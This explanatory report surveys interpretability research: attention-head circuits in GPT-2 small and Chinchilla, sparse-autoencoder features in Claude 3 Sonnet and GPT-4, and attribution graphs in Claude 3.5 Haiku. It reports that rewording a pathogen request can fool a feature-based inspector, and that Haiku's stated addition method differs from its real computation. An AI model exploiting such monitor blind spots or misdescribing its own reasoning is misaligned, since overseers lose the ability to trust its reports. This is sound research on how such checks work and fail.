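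Some of this reflects real differences in what each ablation tests, rather than measurement error. Setting a head's output to zero deletes everything it writes, including any signal that a name should come next. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences keeps that signal and deletes only the information about which name, so it tests for a smaller circuit. Miller and colleagues confirmed that the correct circuit depends on the ablation even in a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known, because a program had compiled it from known instructions. One of its connections carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every text. That connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another text.

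The comparison text can also affect which circuit researchers find. In another well-studied task, GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a year later than the first. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the circuit can change substantially depending on whether the comparison year ends in 00 or 01.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried the approach on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They chose a behaviour that smaller models lack, answering multiple-choice questions. On the MMLU benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing among A, B, C and D. The large version did so 68 per cent of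 the time. The study covers only how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, not how it works out which answer is right.

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads in total. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could calculate each component's direct contribution to the output scores without separate runs. Just 45 components (32 heads and the neuron blocks of 13 layers) account for 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. When the researchers inserted the outputs of all 45 from one question into the run on another, they recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

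The most important of these are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final position to the letter in front of the right answer and copy it to the output. Their queries depend on earlier heads called "content gatherers", which carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Of the other output heads, some attend about equally to all four letters, some attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, and some seem to amplify what is already in the residual stream. The boundaries between these groups are not sharp.

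So far the method had worked much as it did on GPT-2 small, but it was harder to work out what information the correct letter heads use. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could reduce each of the heads' queries and keys to three numbers without loss of performance. In this space the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the cluster of the right answer. The researchers hypothesised that the clusters stand for "first item in a list", "second item" and so on. If that is right, the heads should work for any labels.

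They changed the prompts to find out. Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, the three-number version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The queries and keys for the new labels still pointed in roughly the same directions but were weaker. The heads seem to use both general information about position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D.

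Lieberum and colleagues also tried to write the heads' operation as a short program, with a variable for the item number. They concluded that such names are only approximately correct, and that the details they leave out probably determine what happens with unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D. Testing the explanation only on ordinary exam questions would not have revealed this problem.

The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when patched individually, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They suspected that backup behaviour like that in GPT-2 small caused some other confusing results.

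### Leaving the search to an algorithm

Both studies depended on people to decide which heads to examine next. GPT-2 small has 9,504 possible connections from one head to a head in a later layer, and Chinchilla has about 13 million.

ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, automates the search. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes, it works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time, and deletes those with the smallest effect on the result. The remaining connections form the circuit. The researcher still has to choose the task, the comparison texts and the threshold for deletion, and work out what the circuit's parts do.

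Patching every connection separately is slow, so most newer methods estimate the effects. Attribution patching uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the activations on the two texts, for all connections at once. The estimate fails when the output does not change at a steady rate. Suppose an activation passes through a ReLU and is −1 on the first text and 3 on the second. The gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but the real effect is 3. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. With five evenly spaced points, four lie above zero, so the average gradient is 0.8 and the estimate is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes another correction, which also accounts for how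 the gradient changes.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on equal terms. Each method has to produce circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1 per cent of a model's connections. The main score is the average distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's across these sizes, so 0 is best. A method would score 0.03 if its circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour until they held 3 per cent of the connections, and all of it from then on. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit. For that network, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Higher is better, and guessing would score 0.5.

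| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), names | Llama-3.1 (8 billion), names | Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

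The version in the last row did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching did badly on two of the three networks where it was practical. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples, and that the effect of removing connections one at a time is a poor guide to the effect of removing many together. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour almost perfectly and still contain many of the wrong parts. Only the last column checks whether a method has found the right connections, and the best score any method achieved there was 0.81.

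In a shared task on the same benchmark, three teams submitted eight methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report gains from averaging several methods and from dropping connections whose effect changes sign between samples of texts. Dropping these connections lowered the distance to 0.02 for GPT-2 small on the names task, but for Llama-3.1 on simple multiple-choice questions the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients. Averaging methods did best on a second score, which is higher the more strongly a circuit favours the right answer. On the names task, the circuits found by averaging favoured the right answer on average 2.4 times as strongly as GPT-2 small itself. Such circuits may help to locate the parts that promote an answer, but their high scores do not show that they closely match the model.

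The benchmark has not settled how to judge a circuit. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) says circuit discovery gives strong causal evidence but is resource-intensive and sensitive to the set-up and comparison texts. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several checks instead of one score because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. Some researchers have moved from studying attention heads to studying sparse features, which they connect in a separate attribution graph for each answer.

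The indirect-object circuit has become too famous to be a good test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that appears to rediscover it may only be repeating published results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main heads and credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and most of his co-authors worked at Redwood Research.

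### Size, cost, coverage and remainder

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion. Skilled labour was the main resource needed to study both. Lieberum and colleagues call the manual work "very labor intensive", and Wang and colleagues skipped some checks for lack of time.

In GPT-2 small, 26 of the 144 attention heads reproduce 87 per cent of the score difference between two names, as measured with the original ablation method on sentences from 15 templates. What remains unexplained includes the role of the neurons, why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and what caused the failures in the completeness test. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, also found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of them attend to neither name, so the explanation does not apply unchanged.

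In Chinchilla, 45 of about 5,200 heads and neuron blocks account for 80 per cent of the positive direct contributions to the right letter on six MMLU topics. The same heads were also largely responsible for the right letter on artificial questions that required no knowledge, which suggests the finding is not limited to those topics. Most of the circuit that feeds these components is still unmapped, as is everything Chinchilla does to work out which answer is right.

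## Millions of concepts extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

A circuit like the one for "Mary" and "John" covers a single behaviour, which researchers have to choose before they start looking. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tried a broader approach. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break down the contents of a commercial model's residual stream at one depth into features, whatever the text was about. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes the work on OpenAI's GPT-4.

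### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes x, the list of numbers at one position in the text, and computes an activation for every feature in its dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights as long as x, the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and bᵢ sets how strong the match must be before the feature becomes active. The decoder then rebuilds x by adding up a fixed direction dᵢ for each active feature, plus a constant list c:

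x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these weights to make the loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by the number λ. A dictionary has far more features than x has numbers, so it can rebuild x in many ways, and the penalty favours those that use few features. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because it could otherwise be avoided during training by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

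Researchers work out what a feature stands for after training the autoencoder, mainly by reading the texts that activate the feature most. They don't specify the concepts in advance.

The two-neuron network from the first section is small enough to show the calculation. Its read-out is already an encoder, except that its weights were chosen rather than trained. Suppose the decoder uses the same five directions and λ is 0.1.

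| Text | Activations | Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French prose | 1.00, 0.00 | French 0.69 | 0.69, 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| French prose with a date | 1.31, 0.95 | French 1.00, date 1.00 | 1.31, 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| French verse | 0.19, 0.59 | date 0.31 | 0.10, 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The reconstruction in the first row is too short. Training would lengthen it, but only to 0.95, because beyond that the extra penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. Gao and colleagues avoided it by dropping the penalty and using TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

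The last row has the lowest loss of the three even though its only active feature is wrong, since the text contains no date. The loss measures how accurately the dictionary rebuilds the activations and how sparsely it does so, and a dictionary can have a low loss without its features being the ones the model uses. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is only a proxy for what they want.

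### Four dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Gao and colleagues chose a point five sixths of the way through GPT-4. In both studies, many features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
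|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's smaller dictionary therefore had more working features than Anthropic's largest. Gao and colleagues attribute this to two changes: they started training with the encoder and decoder pointing in the same directions, and they added a loss term that trains dead features to reduce the remaining error. Without such measures, up to 90 per cent of features died in their tests.

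On average, fewer than 300 of the millions of possible features were active at each position in Claude 3 Sonnet, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. A person would still have to read hundreds of labels to understand what the model represents at a single word, and up to 35 per cent of the variance would be missing.

### Testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature

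The best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the texts that activate it most strongly mention the bridge, while texts that activate it more weakly include mentions of similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also activates on descriptions of the bridge in Russian and Korean and on pictures of it, although Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary only on text.

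To test whether the feature affects the model's behaviour, the researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum while Sonnet answered a question. Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This kind of intervention, called steering, shows that the feature can control what the model writes. But such a high activation never occurs in normal use, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the feature ordinarily does.

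A feature for programming errors provides better evidence, because the researchers tested what does and doesn't activate it. It is active on a misspelt variable name such as "rihgt", a division by zero, and similar mistakes in other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its activation on correct code made Sonnet predict an error message, and setting it far below zero on faulty code made Sonnet predict the output the code would have produced without the fault.

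Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they are easy to interpret. They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write explanations and predict activations from them. The predictions were much more accurate for the features. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so most features were not simply copies of single neurons.

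It is harder to check whether a feature is active every time its concept appears. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a feature is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an earlier automatic scoring method gave a high mark to the explanation "stop", which is too broad. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), many of the GPT-4 features remain difficult to interpret, and many have no clear pattern.

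### What GPT-4 lost

Gao and colleagues also measured how much of GPT-4's ability to predict text the dictionary preserves. They replaced the residual stream at the chosen layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and let the remaining layers run as usual. GPT-4's predictions dropped to about the level of a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on the more common measure, the share of the loss recovered compared with setting the stream to zero. Zeroing the whole stream raises the loss greatly, which pushes up the score. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the comparison with training compute, which shows how much compute it takes to gain the last few per cent.

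The substitution affected just one layer. Replacing every layer in this way would let errors from one reconstruction feed into the next.

### What a larger dictionary buys

Reconstruction improves steadily as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to this for GPT-4. For a dictionary of n features with k active at a time, the unexplained share of the variance is approximately

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

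The second term does not contain n, so enlarging the dictionary can't reduce it. Putting numbers into the formula gives the following shares.

| Features in the dictionary | Unexplained with 32 active | Unexplained with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The last two rows are only illustrative, because they go far beyond anything OpenAI trained. The formula also assumes that training continues until the error stops falling, which OpenAI could not do for the 16-million-feature dictionary. Still, if the formula holds, going from 16 million features to a billion, with 32 active, would remove only a sixth of the remaining error. Gao and colleagues also found that, within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed more features to reach the same error.

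Dictionaries with more features also include rarer concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Among several hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that how often a concept appears largely determines whether it gets a feature. In each dictionary, a concept has about an even chance of getting its own feature if its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For a dictionary with 12 million live features, that is roughly once in 12 million words. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

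A dictionary can represent a concept even if no one feature stands for it. For example, a dictionary without a feature for New York City could still represent it by combining "large city that is not a capital" with "in New York state". But someone who searched the labels for New York City would not find it, which matters if they are looking for something rare and dangerous.

The computing power needed to find rare concepts rises quickly. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, ten times as many features require ten times as much training data. Computation grows with the product of the two, so it rises a hundredfold. Gao and colleagues found that data needs grew more slowly for GPT-4, which would make the increase in computation about 45-fold, though they expect that trend to break at some point. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude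 short of all the features in Sonnet. Finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did, and they concluded that the field must find far more efficient methods. OpenAI estimates that a full map of a leading model would contain billions or even trillions of features.

### Features that split

A model may not have a definite number of features. Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the next has two, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. Larger dictionaries also contain new features, such as a group for earthquakes that has no counterpart in the smallest.

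Splitting can lower the loss, as the two-neuron example shows. French prose with a date incurs a penalty of 0.20 because it activates two features, each at strength 1. If the dictionary had a sixth feature pointing in the direction of the combined activations, that feature alone could reconstruct them exactly at strength 1.62, with a penalty of 0.16. Training would therefore tend to add a feature for "French text with a date" if such texts were common, even if the network represented French and dates only separately.

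So the number of features found depends partly on the size of the dictionary. The eleven San Francisco features may all be meaningful, but they don't show that the model divides San Francisco into eleven parts.

### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

Researchers only partly understand why the error has a floor. Gao and colleagues had not expected one, since a large enough dictionary could in principle reconstruct everything by holding an entry for every possible state of the network, although such a dictionary would explain nothing. They suspect that some of the stream's contents have too little structure for sparse features to capture.

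Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this unexplained part in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using dictionaries that others had trained on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They tried to predict each dictionary's error from the original activations by linear regression, which uses only weighted sums. The regressions predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the size of the error and 15 to 72 per cent of the error itself, depending on the model, layer and dictionary. They would have predicted almost nothing if the error were random noise.

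This divides the error into two parts. The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably includes features that a larger dictionary would find. The other part, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across dictionaries of very different sizes when the number of active features was fixed. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

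The new autoencoders that the researchers trained on the nonlinear error alone reconstructed it less well, and their features were harder to interpret. Still, leaving out the nonlinear error damages the model's predictions about as much as one would expect from the size of the error.

This lower limit on the error may come from the type of autoencoder rather than from the model. Choosing the active features more carefully for each input reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, but using the dictionaries of earlier layers reduced it more. A different method might therefore capture some of the remaining error, though a larger version of the same method probably won't.

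### Different starting weights, different features

If the features belong to the model, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of TopK dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features between the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

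Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each for Pythia-160M, a small open model, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Training more dictionaries increased the overlap slowly. With nine for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others.

Many of these unshared features had good explanations. One stood for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to recognise the texts that activate the feature. So a convincing label doesn't show that a second run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

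Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty, like Anthropic's, agreed more than those trained with TopK, like OpenAI's. Agreement also fell as dictionaries grew. This is a concern for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 because their largest dictionaries have over a hundred times as many features as the one for Llama.

More recent work makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one dictionary reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. Most features reappeared either in nearly all of the other dictionaries or, less often, in almost none.

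Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to represent superficial things such as word fragments or punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries lie in much the same region of activation space. The dictionaries seem to describe this shared region using different directions, just as any point on a map can be located by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west. If so, the region is a property of the model, while the individual features are partly a product of chance.

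### Features from untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and checked whether the features looked interpretable.

The transformers were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote explanations for 100 random features from each dictionary, then used each explanation to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. Its scores were similar for trained and untrained transformers, especially the larger ones. The scores fell to roughly chance only in a control experiment, in which the researchers gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared.

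The likely reason is that text is already sparse, in that most words appear rarely, and even a network with random weights turns the same word into similar activations. A dictionary can then find a feature for "bridge", and a language model can describe it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about bridges.

The features did differ in how abstract they were. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they stayed tied to one word or a few. So Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries find nothing real in trained models. Their result undermines automatic scores as evidence of learned computation, including the scores used to compare features with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. It weakens the evidence from steering much less, as it does the evidence from a feature that recognises programming errors in several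 languages.

### Paraphrases

A feature that stands for a concept should usually stay active when someone rewords the sentence. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) tested this on five small open models, using both sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes. Its opening example is a request about growing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the most active features describe workplace culture, so an inspector who relied on them would approve the request.

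They changed the text in three ways. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. The second replaced every content word before the position they examined, and the third used a language model to rewrite the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If 15 of the 20 stay the same, the two lists contain 25 different features, and the overlap is 15 / 25 = 0.6.

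The table gives the overlap for sparse autoencoders in the layer where it was lowest.

| Model | One synonym | All content words | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The drops of 73 and 95 per cent that Ladner and Althoff highlight occurred only with the dictionary for GPT-2, the worst case. For Gemma 2, an overlap of 0.62 means that about 15 of the 20 features stay the same when one word is replaced with a synonym, and 0.33 means that about 10 stay the same after a complete rewrite. Transcoders did better than autoencoders on GPT-2 but worse on both Gemma models. The researchers could try only some of the possible rewordings, so the true worst-case overlaps may be even lower.

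They then used formal verification, which proves a statement for every point in a region instead of testing examples. For each layer, they drew a region around the activations that the reworded sentences produced. A verifier then calculated an upper limit on the difference between the activations and their reconstruction anywhere in that region. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, it proved that no number in the reconstruction would be off by more than 1. Rewording the sentence can shift the model's own activations by as much, so this guarantee is not very reassuring. The proven limits were worse in later layers, but so were the errors that the researchers found by searching for bad cases, so the verifier's overestimates are not the only cause.

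They then retrained the dictionary for layer 6 with the verifier's result as part of the loss. This lowered the proven bound on the error by about 90 per cent and left only 14 features active on average. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay active under rewording.

A faithful dictionary should show different features if the model is computing something different. When the researchers replaced a single word, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases. Synonyms from a database also do not always preserve the meaning. The overlap figures therefore don't show whether the dictionary or the model is fragile. Either would still be a problem for an inspector who wants to block dangerous requests by watching a few features.

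### Size, cost, coverage and remainder

Anthropic and OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The dictionaries were also very large. One with 16 million features would need about 320 billion weights for a single layer if the residual stream held 10,000 numbers per position. OpenAI had to split its dictionary into 512 parts to train it on 40 billion tokens. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 people at the time. Neither study reports a financial cost.

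For Claude 3 Sonnet, the features explain at least 65 per cent of the variance in the middle layer's activations. For GPT-4, the reconstruction preserves as much predictive ability as a model trained with 10 per cent of the original compute would have, or 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's predictive ability by a more lenient measure. Each dictionary covers only one layer, so these figures don't show how much of the whole model has been explained.

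Anthropic's dictionaries leave out up to a third of the variance in Sonnet's middle layer, an unknown number of rare concepts, and all of its other layers. Their training data contained no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with users, so they may also lack features specific to its role as an assistant. Even a complete list of features would not show how the model computes them or what it does with them.

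## Tracing single answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on how a model's features work together to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Both papers explain one answer at a time. For each prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to the next token and how they influenced each other.

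### Replacing the neurons

A sparse autoencoder can't show how a feature at one depth affects a later feature, because the path between them runs through neurons, many of which are polysemantic. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the neurons. It takes in the same list of numbers as a layer's neurons, activates a few features, and uses them to predict what the neurons would write to the stream.

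Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one. For the third layer, the calculation is

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream, E₃ is the encoder's table of weights, and a₃ is the list of feature activations. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. D₁₃ holds the weights with which features in layer 1 write to layer 3, and ŷ₃ is the prediction. Training reduces the squared difference between the predictions and the neurons' actual output, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

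Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merges them into features at layer 1. But in the single-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other. If the model itself does this, the merging hides the interaction and makes the cross-layer graph inaccurate.

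Replacing the neurons in every layer with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50 per cent of cases. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher.

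That figure does not apply to Haiku. Haiku's largest transcoder, which had 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the small model, even though it used more features per token (235 on average, against 88).

### An exact copy for one prompt

The replacement disagrees with the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. If the neurons add 5.0 to one number in the stream and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the researchers add an error term of 0.8. They do the same at every layer and position. They also fix the attention heads' shares, and the factors that rescale the stream before each step, at the values recorded from the original model.

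The corrected copy reproduces the original's activations and output exactly because the error terms make up any difference. Even a very bad transcoder would match perfectly with large enough error terms, so the match is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

The benefit is that influences between features now simply add up. The contribution of one feature to another is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight, which depends on what the first feature writes and what the second one reads. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 3.0 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature that promotes capital cities in general has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.4, and the error terms contribute 0.3. The input to the "Austin"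 feature is then

3.0 × 0.5 + 2.0 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.6

so Texas accounts for 58 per cent of it and the errors for 12 per cent. The graph has a node for each active feature, prompt token, error term and likely output, and an arrow for each contribution.

Unexplained contributions accumulate along a path. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, researchers can trace 64 per cent of the influence back over two steps but only 41 per cent over four. For one prompt on the small model, features supplied 80 per cent of the inputs to the important nodes, but researchers could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt. With single-layer transcoders, whose paths are longer, they could trace 37 per cent.

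Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows that affect the output least. This was the trade-off for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Share of important inputs that the remaining features supply |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default setting) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

The researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them. They group features with similar roles by hand, and the finished diagram might have ten boxes.

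### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku could answer "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or by using a memorised link from "Dallas" and "capital" straight to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues found two routes from Dallas to Austin in the graph. In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". This group and the Texas features both strengthen a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of the right answer. In the second, the Dallas features connect directly to the Austin features, bypassing Texas.

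This account describes the corrected copy, so the researchers tested whether it also describes Haiku by changing groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group instead, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

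In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which California features appeared where the Texas features had been. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the answer. The California features also did more than make the model write about California, since it named the state's capital. Similar swaps with places other than US states also worked but needed stronger activations.

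The swap shows that Haiku can use a representation of the state as an intermediate step, but not how much of the original answer came from this step and how much from the direct connections. The researchers also suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Like the setting for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, these values never occur in normal use.

*ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues (2026) found very similar circuitry for the same two steps in another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

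### Planned rhymes and a sum with two paths

Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also raised the probability of the word "like", which sets up the comparison. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

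When the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 random poems, the next line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases. In the couplet, the same change had no effect at any other position. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack the right features for the others, or Haiku may not always plan.

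More surprisingly, Haiku used two separate paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5, and only 95 fits both. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the path for the size stayed mostly intact and Haiku answered 98. Adding the remaining digit to itself could explain this, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it doesn't explain why Haiku answered 91 rather than 92 when they suppressed the feature for 9.

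When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it does not appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data but learns to add by a different process, so its explanation need not match its method. A model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence about what it computed.

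The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

Ameisen and colleagues could also check their own labels, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had first thought, from ordinary text examples, that the feature for 6 + 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", which would also cover 7 + 8. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features that can't be tested as thoroughly, such as the many kinds involved in refusals.

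### One prompt in four

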